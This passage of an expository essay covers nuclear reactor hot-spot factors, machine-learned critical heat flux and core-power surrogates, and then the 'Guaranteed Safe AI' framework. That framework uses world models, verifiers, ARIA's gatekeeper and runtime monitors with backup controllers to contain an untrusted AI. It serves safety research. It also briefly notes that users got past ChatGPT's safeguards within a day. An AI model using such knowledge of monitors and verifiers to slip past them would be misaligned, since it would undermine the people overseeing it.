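If the pebble bed itself helped cause the AVR's high temperatures, the problem could also affect other pebble-bed reactors. *Individual pebble temperature peaking factor due to local pebble arrangement* (Sobes, Forget and Kadak, 2021) took the AVR's result as the starting point for studying a peaking factor for single spheres. PBMR held that the hot gas came from special features of the AVR that other designs do not share, and reported that a simulation with the real loading history agreed very well with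 the measurements. Moormann thought that dense regions and clusters of fresh fuel remained possible causes. The AVR's builders had cut indentations into the side wall to prevent dense packing, and these worked in a model with small metal balls in air. Moormann doubted that the model settled the matter, because graphite has much more friction in hot helium than in air.

Five years after PBMR's reply, Küppers and colleagues concluded that several causes probably acted together and that nobody had clearly proved which. They did not rule out dense packing. A simulation that matches the wires well is weaker evidence than it appears, because the hottest spheres give only a lower bound on the peak temperature and several combinations of causes can produce temperatures above 1,280 °C.

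Simulations of single spheres and the gaps between them are also hard to check against experiments. Nuclear Engineering International reported that engineers at NRG, a Dutch nuclear research company, searched the literature for experiments to check their own simulations of this kind and found none. Instead, they compared their simulations with a more fundamental one of a very small, idealized bed, which took eight months to run on around 60 computers.

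### Caesium in the coolant circuit

Moormann estimated that several percent of a full core's inventory of caesium-137 and strontium-90 ended up in the AVR's coolant circuit, orders of magnitude more than predicted. The release rose steeply between 1974 and 1976, after the operators raised the mean outlet temperature from 850 to 950 °C.

PBMR and other supporters of the design blame the fuel. A batch of 2,400 spheres loaded from December 1973 had many defective particles, and strontium escapes easily from the older carbide fuel. Moormann estimates that the faulty batch accounts for only 10 to 30 percent of the rise in caesium and attributes most of the contamination to overheating, because caesium can diffuse even through intact coatings if they stay hot long enough.

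Küppers and colleagues consider the cause of the 1974–76 rise unresolved, but they find it plausible that the high temperatures caused the contamination, since most publications report that release depends strongly on temperature. The timing fits both explanations, because the faulty batch and the higher temperature came within three months of each other.

### The factor that would have been needed

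For gas to reach 1,280 °C, its temperature rise had to be 1.48 times the mean rise. AVR-3D accounts for a factor of 1.28, so an engineering factor of at least 1.16 would have been needed to explain the rest. With AVR-70, which the operators used when they raised the temperature in 1974, the engineering factor would have had to be 1.38.

Clinch River's three-sigma factor for the coolant, 1.264, would have raised AVR-3D's bound to about 1,370 °C, well above the top wire's melting point. The same factor gives about 1,255 °C with AVR-80 and 1,195 °C with AVR-70, both below it. Whether a conventional margin would have been enough therefore depended on which code was used, and nobody could rank the codes by accuracy without measurements inside the bed.

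The AVR's designers also had little basis for choosing a factor. The 5 percent allowance in water reactors is based on comparisons with about a thousand flux maps. The best equivalent at the AVR was the 1972 test, where the measured rise was about 7 percent above the calculated one. Applying a factor of 1.07 to AVR-70 gives a bound of about 1,050 °C at the higher operating temperature, which is more than 200 °C too low. The 1972 result came from a cooler core with different fuel and a different loading pattern, and several of the suspected causes were biases that could change with each of these.

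The hot-spot factor for Japan's HTTR, a helium-cooled reactor with fixed fuel blocks, leaves a calculated margin of about 200 °C on the fuel temperature. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) measured the temperature of a control rod in the reactor with melt wires, and it plans to use such measurements to justify a smaller margin.

### Cooler gas in newer designs

Later pebble-bed reactors avoid part of the problem by running cooler. China's HTR-PM is based on the HTR-Modul-200, a German design with a mean outlet temperature of 700 °C. Helium heats up by 450 °C in the HTR-Modul-200 core, compared with 684 °C in the AVR, so the same fractional error in the temperature rise is about a third smaller in degrees.

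Osman, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors*, tested how uncertain inputs affect the German design. They varied the inlet temperature, helium flow and reactor power separately, with 200 random samples for each. The 95 percent ranges were about ±4 percent for inlet temperature and helium flow and ±10 percent for power, which had the largest effect on fuel temperature. In a simulated loss of helium flow with an uncertain inlet temperature, the fuel stayed within its limit by a fairly large margin.

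None of those inputs describes packing or bypass, the two main suspected causes of the high temperatures at the AVR. The model is also two-dimensional and treats the bed as a porous material, so it cannot represent a lopsided core or a single cluster of spheres. Osman and colleagues chose inputs with published uncertainty ranges, and no such range exists for a dense region in the bed. They present the study as a demonstration that others can extend.

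## Machine-learned models of critical heat flux and core power

In two parts of reactor analysis, researchers now fit models to data rather than build them from physical equations, as engineers did with the codes that underestimated the AVR's temperatures. One kind of model predicts the critical heat flux, the numerator of the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR). The other predicts the power distribution of a proposed core, so that a computer can quickly compare thousands of designs.

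Models of critical heat flux and core power often use a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the formula reproduces a set of examples. Older correlations such as W-3 are also fits to test data, but engineers chose their form and fitted far fewer constants. A network can follow the data more closely, but its error can be much larger on new cases than on the examples. The error allowance therefore depends heavily on which new cases the network's developers test.

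### 24,579 heated tubes

In 2019 the NRC released 24,579 measurements of critical heat flux from 59 sources, covering more than 60 years of experiments. In every test, water flowed up an evenly heated tube and cooling dropped sharply at the outlet. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency formed a task force on machine learning in 2022 and used this database for the first benchmark. Participants predict the critical heat flux from the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux (mass flow per unit of area) and the outlet quality. Quality is the share of the flow that is steam, calculated from an energy balance, and is negative when the water is below boiling.

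Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, trained three networks on 80 percent of the database, used another 10 percent to choose the networks' design, and kept the last 10 percent, 2,458 tubes, for the final test. One network predicts the critical heat flux directly. The other two are hybrids that predict the difference between the measured value and an estimate from an older correlation, Biasi's or Bowring's. The networks' inputs included the condition of the water at the inlet instead of the outlet quality.

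They also tested the models on 224 tube experiments that Bennett's group at Harwell in England published in 1967, which are not in the database.

| Model | Mean error, held-out tubes | Largest error, held-out tubes | Mean error, Bennett tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi correlation | 20.6% | 4,630% | 9.5% |
| Bowring correlation | 9.0% | 109% | 9.4% |
| Network alone | 3.3% | 68% | 7.8% |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5% | 4,446% | 3.6% |
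| Bowring hybrid | 2.9% | 607% | 6.1% |

The mean errors exclude the 12 largest errors on the held-out tubes and the Bennett cases in which a correlation predicted zero. The Bowring hybrid has the lowest mean error on the held-out tubes, but its worst prediction is much further off than the Bowring correlation's worst. Only 0.27 percent of the hybrid's predictions were wrong by more than 25 percent, so the outlier would hardly affect a 95 percent bound.

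The mean error of the network alone rose from 3.3 to 7.8 percent on the 224 Bennett experiments, even though they all lie inside the range of the training data. Tubes held out at random usually come from the same laboratories and test series as the training tubes, so the network has learned from similar tests, and data from a new laboratory are harder to predict. Some of the increase may come from the Bennett measurements, because the thermocouples were 3 to 12 inches apart and located the point of dryout only roughly.

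### Networks that agree with each other

An average error on held-out data gives the same allowance for every prediction. Several methods try to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction separately. In an ensemble, developers train the same network many times from different random starting values and use the spread of the predictions. A Bayesian neural network gives each parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value, and repeated sampling from those distributions also produces a spread of predictions.

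*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods and a third, based on layered Gaussian processes, on the dryout cases in the database. The third did worse by most measures. With 7,350 training points, ensembles of 20 networks had mean errors of 1.8 to 1.9 percent and estimated standard deviations averaging 1.3 to 1.5 percent. Calibration plots showed good agreement between the size of the actual errors and the model's estimates.

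They then repeated the training with only nine points. The ensemble without a correlation had a mean error of 35 percent, while the Biasi hybrid had a mean error of 6.1 percent, slightly better than the Biasi correlation alone. However, the hybrid's reported standard deviation averaged only 1.9 percent, so the usual 95 percent margin of 1.645 standard deviations would be 3.2 percent, about half the mean error.

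The 20 hybrids agree closely because they all start from the same correlation and are trained on the same nine points, so the differences between them do not reveal any bias they share. The error of the Bayesian network without a correlation was easier to detect. It predicted about 2,250 kW/m² for nearly every tube and had a mean error of 90 percent, but its reported standard deviation of 58 percent would have warned a user not to trust it.

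With plenty of data, disagreement between networks accounts for little of the total error. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, filtered the NRC database down to 22,872 points and trained a Bayesian network on 80 percent of them. The network also estimated the scatter of the measurements around its predictions. The average standard deviation was 2.2 percent from uncertainty in the network's parameters and 8.6 percent from the scatter, or 8.9 percent when combined by root-sum-square. An allowance based on the 2.2 percent alone would cover a quarter of the combined figure.

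Cazzola and colleagues interpret the larger part of the scatter as variability intrinsic to the physics. That is probably too strong, because the scatter also depends on which variables the inputs omit. Two tubes with the same diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and outlet quality can reach different critical heat fluxes if the water entered them in different conditions. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), adding the heated length to the other four inputs reduced a network's mean error on held-out tubes from 13.8 to 8.8 percent. Part of the apparently random scatter therefore comes from missing inputs, and adding a variable can reduce it.

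### Conformal prediction and the 95/95 limit

Conformal prediction puts an error bound on any trained model's predictions without assuming that its errors follow a normal distribution. The developers keep n measurements out of the training data, compute the size of the model's error on each and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 95 percent coverage, they take the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction.

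Cazzola and colleagues did this with 300 measurements, so the bound was the 286th smallest error, 302 kW/m². It covered 93.1 percent of the test data instead of the intended 95 percent. In a second version, they trained another network to predict the size of the first network's error and scaled the bound accordingly. The scaled bounds covered 96.9 percent, and their average half-width fell from 31 to 23 percent of the prediction.

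They say the fixed bound fell short because it cannot adapt to different conditions, but chance can also explain the shortfall. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states the guarantee as an average over all the data sets the developers might have drawn, not for the one they drew. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor's true coverage varies between these data sets according to a beta distribution. When the bound is the 286th smallest of 300 errors, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 1.3 percentage points. With the finite test set also included, a result of 93.1 percent or lower would occur about one time in twelve.

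Under the same distribution, the conformal bound covers at least 95 percent of cases with only 54 percent confidence, compared with 95 percent confidence for a 95/95 limit. Its true coverage falls below 95 percent if at most 14 of the 300 independent errors exceed the true 95th percentile. The expected number is 15, and the chance of 14 or fewer is 46 percent.

A 95/95 bound needs a larger error from the same list. If the developers take the 292nd smallest, there is a 3.4 percent chance that the true coverage is below 95 percent, so the confidence is above 95 percent. The 59 simulations used in a pipe-break analysis are based on the same reasoning. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this type of guarantee for a single predictor, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also recommends a guarantee that accounts for an unlucky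 draw of calibration data.

A conformal interval differs from a DNBR limit in two other ways. It is two-sided, although only overprediction of the critical heat flux is dangerous. If the errors are symmetric, a 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent of cases on the dangerous side, so it is stricter than a one-sided 95 percent bound. Its coverage is also an average over the whole database, so a fixed bound may cover far less than 95 percent of cases for quality between 0.25 and 0.5, where the mechanism changes from DNB to dryout. In that range, some of the scaled bounds were wider than 100 percent of the prediction, while most were below 40 percent for water below its boiling point.

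### From tubes to rod bundles

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the test data. Reactor fuel does not meet this assumption because its rods stand in bundles, where water moves between the channels. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026) tested tube-trained models on one reference bundle. A larger 2026 study by Furlong and Monteiro's group then tested six such models, without retraining, on 4,863 experiments with square bundles of 9 to 25 rods. The group simulated each experiment with CTF, a subchannel code, at the power where cooling had collapsed in the test, and compared the predicted critical heat flux with the measured one.

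Each type of model was trained twice, once using only local conditions (diameter, pressure, mass flux and quality) and once with the heated length as well. Some of the hybrid models start from the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, a standard table of critical heat flux.

| Method | Median error, held-out tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle cases wrong by over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 correlation | – | 24.5% | 49% |
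| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Network alone, local | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Network alone, with length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
| Table hybrid, local | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Table hybrid, with length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |

All the learned models in the table did better on bundles than W-3 and the lookup table, but their median errors were two to four times as large as on tubes. The lookup-table hybrid with heated length was the best model on tubes, so a developer who had only tube data would have chosen it. On bundles it was the second worst of the six learned models, ahead of only a Bowring hybrid.

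The tube results for the table hybrids are also probably too favourable. The lookup table is based on the same NRC database, so it contains information about the held-out tubes. Furlong's group had rejected the table as a starting point for this reason in its 2025 dryout study. The bundle experiments do not have this problem.

Checking each input separately made the bundles look closer to the tube training data than they were. Every input was within the range of the tube data in 67 percent of the bundle cases, but a combination of ordinary values can still be new, such as a wide channel with a flow that occurred only in narrow tubes. A stricter test is whether a case falls inside the convex hull, the smallest convex boundary around all the training points. Only 49 percent of the bundle cases fell inside it for the local inputs, and 36 percent with heated length added. The typical distance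 from a bundle case to the nearest tube case was 0.69 standard deviations of the inputs, compared with 0.024 between neighbouring tube cases.

Much of the distance between the bundle cases and the tube data comes from the diameter input. For a tube, this is the tube's diameter, but for the irregular space between rods it is an equivalent diameter calculated from the channel's shape. In a third of the bundle cases, the equivalent diameter exceeded the largest value in the tube data. The network takes both quantities as the same input, although they describe different things.

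The errors also include those of CTF, which supplies the local conditions. In one reference bundle, varying only the coefficient for turbulent mixing between channels changed the DNBR at the critical location by more than 45 percent. The publishers of the bundle database had recommended a coefficient of 0.02 because it minimized the error of their own correlation. Furlong and colleagues instead used a formula from separate mixing experiments to avoid favouring any of the models. An error allowance from this study therefore applies only to a learned model used with CTF and that mixing formula. Westinghouse's limits for the AP1000 also depend on its own subchannel code.

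None of these models could replace a correlation like WRB-2M, which has a DNBR limit of 1.14. The best table hybrid was wrong by more than 25 percent in 29 percent of the bundle cases. If more than about one in six of those errors were overpredictions, then the hybrid predicted more than 1.25 times the measured critical heat flux in over 5 percent of all bundle cases, and its 95/95 limit would have to be above 1.25. That many overpredictions are likely, since the hybrid's errors were fairly balanced between over- and underprediction, though the median prediction for every method was low, which is the safe direction.

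### Learned models of core power

Every refuelling poses a large search problem. One eighth of a core with 157 assemblies has 26 distinct positions, and 26 different assemblies can fill them in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. Designers want a loading pattern that produces energy for as long as possible while F_Q and F_ΔH stay within their limits. They have long used search methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random swaps and accepts worse patterns less and less often. *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning* (2024) applies reinforcement learning, a newer method in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward.

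Searching for a loading pattern can take a long time because a core simulator has to evaluate every candidate. A surrogate is a fast model trained on a slower model's results to imitate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes surrogates that evaluate loading patterns quickly, including one by Trontl and colleagues based on support vector regression, a method of fitting smooth functions, and a neural network by Hedayat and colleagues. *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026) describes a surrogate of a liquid-metal test loop that reduced the computation for each evaluation about 3,000-fold, with normalized errors below 2 percent.

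Developers usually set the error allowance from the model's error on held-out simulations, which again depends on how they choose those simulations. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes networks that predict the share of power in each sixth of a very small reactor core from the positions of its control drums, which are rotating cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side. For each state of the fuel, the developers ran 250 core calculations and used the core's symmetry to turn them into 3,000 data points. They trained on 70 percent, used 15 percent to choose the network's design and tested on the other 15 percent. Unless they kept all 12 versions of each calculation in the same group, most test points had a mirrored or rotated copy in the training data, which would make the test error too low.

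A surrogate's error also measures only its difference from the simulator. If the simulator miscalculates the power near the edge of the core, the surrogate reproduces the mistake, and comparing the two does not reveal it.

### Choosing the lowest of 10,000 predictions

Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak of each design with errors that are independent across designs and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a design picked at random, the true peak has a 95 percent chance of being less than 1.645σ above the prediction, so 1.645σ seems a reasonable margin.

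A search picks the design with the lowest predicted peak, not a random one. If 10,000 designs have nearly equal true peaks, their predictions differ almost entirely because of the surrogate's errors, and the lowest prediction belongs to the design with the most negative error. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is expected to be 3.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the surrogate under-predicts the chosen design's peak by about 3.85σ, and the margin covers less than half of that.

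For the AP1000, the calculated peak can be at most 2.40 before the allowances of 1.05 and 1.03 are applied. Suppose that all 10,000 designs have a true value of 2.45, so none is acceptable, and that σ is 0.03. The lowest prediction will be about 2.45 − 3.85 × 0.03 = 2.33. Adding the margin of 0.05 gives 2.38, so that design appears to comply.

The effect is weaker if the designs really differ. Let the true peaks also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ. A low prediction is then partly due to a low true peak and partly to a lucky error, and the expected under-prediction of the winner is

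3.85σ / √(1 + τ²/σ²)

| Spread of true peaks (τ) | Expected under-prediction of the winner | Chance that it exceeds 1.645σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85σ | almost 100% |
| σ | 2.72σ | 93% |
| 2σ | 1.72σ | 53% |
| 5σ | 0.76σ | 18% |
| 10σ | 0.38σ | 10% |

Even when the true peaks vary ten times as much as the surrogate's errors, the chance of exceeding the margin is 10 percent, twice the intended 5 percent.

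Real searches depart from these assumptions in both directions. Similar loading patterns probably have similar errors, so 10,000 designs may have far fewer independent errors, and with 100 the expected minimum is only 2.51σ below the mean. But a search that learns as it goes concentrates on the most promising patterns, whose true peaks are close together. It may also move towards patterns unlike any in the training data, where σ is larger than the held-out tests indicated. Judge and Bohl's objection to the statistical rule had a similar basis.

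Developers already guard against the same effect when they choose a network. For the rod-bundle study, Furlong's group compared 1,000 configurations of each type of model on a validation set, then reported the best one's error on separate test data. That configuration's validation error would have understated its error on new data, for the same reason that the chosen design's predicted peak is too low.

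### Recalculation and flux maps

For a core design, a new calculation with the full simulator serves the same purpose as separate test data. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) describes this step in a related problem, the design of experiments with small arrangements of nuclear material. The developers search for designs with the help of a neural network, then run the full model on the best one. They call this practice fairly common.

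Recalculating only the winning core with the simulator removes the selection effect almost completely, because the simulator's errors played no direct part in the choice. If designers recalculate the best 100 candidates and take the lowest result, they select again, on the simulator's errors. Similar cores largely share those errors, so the effect should be smaller, but the simulator's own allowance still has to cover it. The AP1000's 5 percent allowance on F_Q probably includes some of the selection effect already, because designers presumably also chose the operating cores behind it for their low calculated peaks.

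Measurements after loading check the simulator as well as the surrogate, but they are less precise than recalculation. In the AP1000 example, the surrogate's error on the chosen design is about 0.12, or 4.7 percent of the true peak. *Improving PWR core simulations by Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis and Bayesian inference* (Castro, Ahnert and colleagues, 2016) gives an uncertainty of 5 percent for measured power in a Spanish PWR. A flux map could easily miss the surrogate's error, so the design has to be recalculated with the simulator before the fuel is loaded.

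Castro and colleagues also used measurements from one fuel cycle to correct predictions for the next, and compared those predictions with measurements only afterwards. The standard deviation of the predicted boron concentration at the start of the second cycle fell from 46 to 4.2 parts per million, and the predicted concentration of 986 parts per million was close to the measured 983. The method corrects errors that persist from one cycle to the next, such as those in nuclear data, but it would not correct an error caused by a search choosing an unusual loading pattern, because the previous cycle had a different pattern.

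U.S. regulators judge safety calculations by general procedures, such as Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) and the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Procedure (EMDAP). Yao and colleagues describe these procedures as basing a simulation's credibility on experimental validation, assessment of the model and propagation of its uncertainties. A learned critical-heat-flux model inside a safety code would have difficulty meeting that standard with tube tests alone, because its errors on bundles differ so much from its errors on tubes. A surrogate that only proposes loading patterns needs less evidence, as long as the plant's safety case uses the approved code's calculation of the final design rather than the surrogate's prediction.

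## AI world models: can a multiplier cover what the state variables leave out?

Some AI safety researchers want to divide work for AI in general between an AI system and a checking program, much as core designers divide it between a surrogate and an approved code. The AI system, capable but untrusted, would propose actions, and the program would allow only those it could prove safe. Such a proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Like a core model, a world model tracks a limited set of quantities, called state variables, and some are averages over an area much larger than the spot where harm occurs.

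*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches. It cites nuclear power plants as systems that must pass exceptionally strict safety certification, but it does not discuss peaking factors. Any conclusion about whether something like a hot-channel factor could work in its framework is therefore an inference from the reactor cases.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

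The framework has three components. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI will observe. The safety specification describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. It gives each policy (a rule that selects the AI's actions) a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates this score, or a bound on it, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. Because the verifier only needs to check the AI's behaviour against the world model, the AI can remain a black box.

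Dalrymple and colleagues want this because tests can miss failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An opponent may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The world model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, to which a modeller can attach probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody has a justified probability. Because of Knightian uncertainty, the model may return a set of distributions instead of one, and the verifier then has to check the specification against every distribution in the set. The model should also include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively overestimate those effects.

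Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how model error weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a policy that is provably safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. The formula is correct if ε bounds the chance of a new error given that the model has been right so far. If ε only bounds the chance of error at each step taken separately, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps for the same ε. Either way, someone has to supply a value for ε, and a new AI system in an open environment has no record like the flux maps behind the AP1000's allowances.

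### ARIA's programme and cheaper proofs

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this idea. ARIA wanted guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents.

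The plan has since changed for two reasons, which Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million in funding, and its theory teams still aim to build languages that can model many domains and soundly overapproximate them. Ammann gives no numerical example of such an approximation for a physical system. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the economy, she suggests that the programme may have to check consistency instead of proving correctness.

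Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds test inputs into the libraries. They show that, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled environment of a RISC-V processor and Linux, the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

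These theorems don't cover larger inputs or faults in a real processor. They also don't cover wrong answers, so a library that unpacked a file incorrectly but did not crash would satisfy the no-crash property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes testing a formally verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the runtime that executes programs written in the proof language Lean. The verified code depended on this runtime.

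When proofs take less work, engineers can extend the theorem to the runtime and the processor. But each extension adds variables to the model, and further proofs about the old variables cannot replace the new ones. Ammann makes the related point that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

Formal checks of physical systems have a similar limit. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal checker on part of the landing computer for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The check covered the design's logic but not the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one estimate attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, a proof that eliminated every software failure would lower the failure rate only from about 50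 to 40 percent.

### From the average of a street to its peak

A model of a program can represent every bit of the program's memory, but a model of a town has to average over the molecules of its air. Suppose an AI schedules deliveries and factory work, and its world model gives the average concentration of a pollutant along each kilometre of street. For one kilometre the average is 1, and the specification forbids a concentration above 2 at any point. Whether the schedule passes depends on how high the peak can be, which depends on what else is known about that kilometre.

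Suppose we know only the average pollutant concentration on a street and that concentrations cannot be negative. If the street is divided into 100 equal parts, each with a uniform concentration, the peak is highest when all the pollutant is in one part, which then has 100 times the average. With n parts, the peak can be n times the average, so it has no upper bound if the parts can be arbitrarily small.

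Now suppose the concentration can change by at most G = 0.8 per kilometre. The highest peak p is at one end of the street, with the concentration falling as fast as allowed towards the other end. Over a length L, the average of this falling line is p − GL/2. Setting it equal to 1 gives

p = 1 + GL/2 = 1 + (0.8 × 1)/2 = 1.4

A peak in the middle would fall off on both sides and could reach only 1.2. If GL is greater than 2, the line reaches zero before the far end, and the bound becomes √(2GL). The bound is higher in two dimensions. For a square cell 1 km on a side, the same gradient limit allows a peak of 1.61, because in the worst case the peak is in a corner, and points in the square are on average 0.77 km from it.

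If the concentration follows a half-cosine, like the power along a bare core, its peak is 1.57 times the average. This exceeds the bound of 1.4 for a gradient limit of 0.8 per kilometre because a half-cosine with an average of 1 has a slope of 4.93 per kilometre at its ends. If we knew only that the gradient stayed below 4.93 per kilometre, the peak could be as high as 3.14, so knowing the shape halves the bound.

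Surveys might instead show only how much the concentration varies, such as a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 100 parts. The peak can then be at most 1 + 0.2√99 = 2.99.

| What is known about the inside of the cell | Highest possible peak |
|---|---|
| Not negative, any distribution | No bound |
| Not negative, 100 equal parts | 100 |
| Standard deviation of 0.2, 100 equal parts | 2.99 |
| Half-cosine shape | 1.57 |
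| Changes by at most 0.8 per km | 1.40 |

The model's output is the same in every row, but only the last two rows satisfy the limit of 2. A multiplier of 1.4 therefore has to come from knowledge of the inside of the cell and cannot substitute for it. The designers of the AVR lacked that knowledge.

The right multiplier also depends on how harm varies with concentration. If harm grows with the square of the concentration, the total harm along a street with a half-cosine profile is 1.23 times the figure calculated from the average concentration. If all the pollutant is in one of the 100 parts, the total harm is 100 times that figure.

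A reactor designer usually applies a factor once, to a calculated state of the core, but a world model predicts a sequence of states, each computed from the one before. An allowance of 5 percent at every step, with no correction in between, compounds to a factor of about 130 after 100 steps.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

Making the uncertainty part of the model is better than multiplying the final answer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider models that are sound abstractions of a more detailed system. A coarse model is a sound abstraction if, whatever state the detailed system moves to next, the coarse model permits a description of that state. A property that holds for every future in the coarse model then holds for every future in the detailed one.

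For the street, the coarse state could consist of the average and the gradient limit G, and the model would have to update both correctly at each step. The verifier would then compare 1 + G/2 with the limit of 2. If new traffic raised G above 2 per kilometre, the proof would fail and the gatekeeper would reject the schedule. If the model is sound but too coarse, the gatekeeper will reject some safe schedules, but it won't accept dangerous ones, as it might with a multiplier chosen by custom.

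The same approach can handle uncertainty between models. Suppose a schedule has a 0.1 percent chance of breaching the limit on an ordinary day but a 10 percent chance in still air. If a modeller gives still air a probability of 1 percent, the overall chance is about 0.2 percent, which would satisfy a 1 percent limit. If nobody can justify that probability, the Knightian treatment requires the model to return both distributions instead of averaging them, and the schedule fails because 10 percent exceeds the 1 percent limit.

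Control engineers have a way of stopping errors from compounding. Robust control looks for a controller that works against every disturbance up to a given size. Let e be the deviation from the planned state. If the controller removes a tenth of the deviation at each step and disturbances add at most 0.05, then

e(next) ≤ 0.9e + 0.05

If each step adds a disturbance of at most 0.05 and carries over 90 percent of the existing deviation, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If the system instead amplifies deviations by 10 percent per step, the same disturbances can add up to 58 after 50 steps. A fixed margin is therefore useful only where something pulls the system back. Engineers can prove that a system will settle by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system settles. Ammann hopes that AI will find such functions for systems too complex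 for people to analyse, while a small trusted program checks each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar treatment of people. Nobody has an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, so the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the plan must be safe for all of them. This can make the plan very restrictive. A car that needs 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² takes 2.2 seconds to stop from 10 m/s (36 km/h). If pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, the car has to treat anyone within 4.3 metres of its path as a possible obstacle. To pass someone 2 metres from its path, it would have to slow to 3 m/s (11 km/h). If the model includes people running at 5 m/s, that person could reach the path in 0.4 seconds, before the car begins to brake, so no speed is provably safe.

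Monitoring can recover some of this lost performance. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs during operation that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Turning the AI off may not be safe, since a moving car, for example, needs a controller. Ammann describes systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller have a joint certificate.

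Sensors every 250 metres along the street would put every point within 125 metres of one. With the gradient limit of 0.8 per kilometre, the concentration at any point could then exceed the nearest reading by at most 0.1, compared with an allowance of 0.4 when only the average is available. Suppose the concentration rises by at most 0.1 per minute, the sensors report every minute, and the backup needs three minutes to stop the emissions. The concentration could rise by 0.4 before the emissions stopped, so the backup must act when a reading reaches 2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.5. Normal operation stays below 1.4, so the monitor would not interrupt it needlessly.

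The monitor can work without a list of causes, as the alarm that compares the four quarters of the AP1000 core does, provided the problem shows up in a measured quantity early enough for the backup to act. A limited operating period has a similar benefit. If a proof covers one day, after which the system must pass again, the model has to be right for only that day.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

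The point about explicit assumptions is right. Ginna's operators also relied on an assumption, that fuel columns had no gaps, which was harder to question because it was built into the calculation. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because causing harm requires less knowledge than ruling it out. An arsonist needs to know only that dry grass burns, while proving that a campfire is safe requires accounting for the wind, the grass, the embers and whoever might pass by.

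### Harms without a unit

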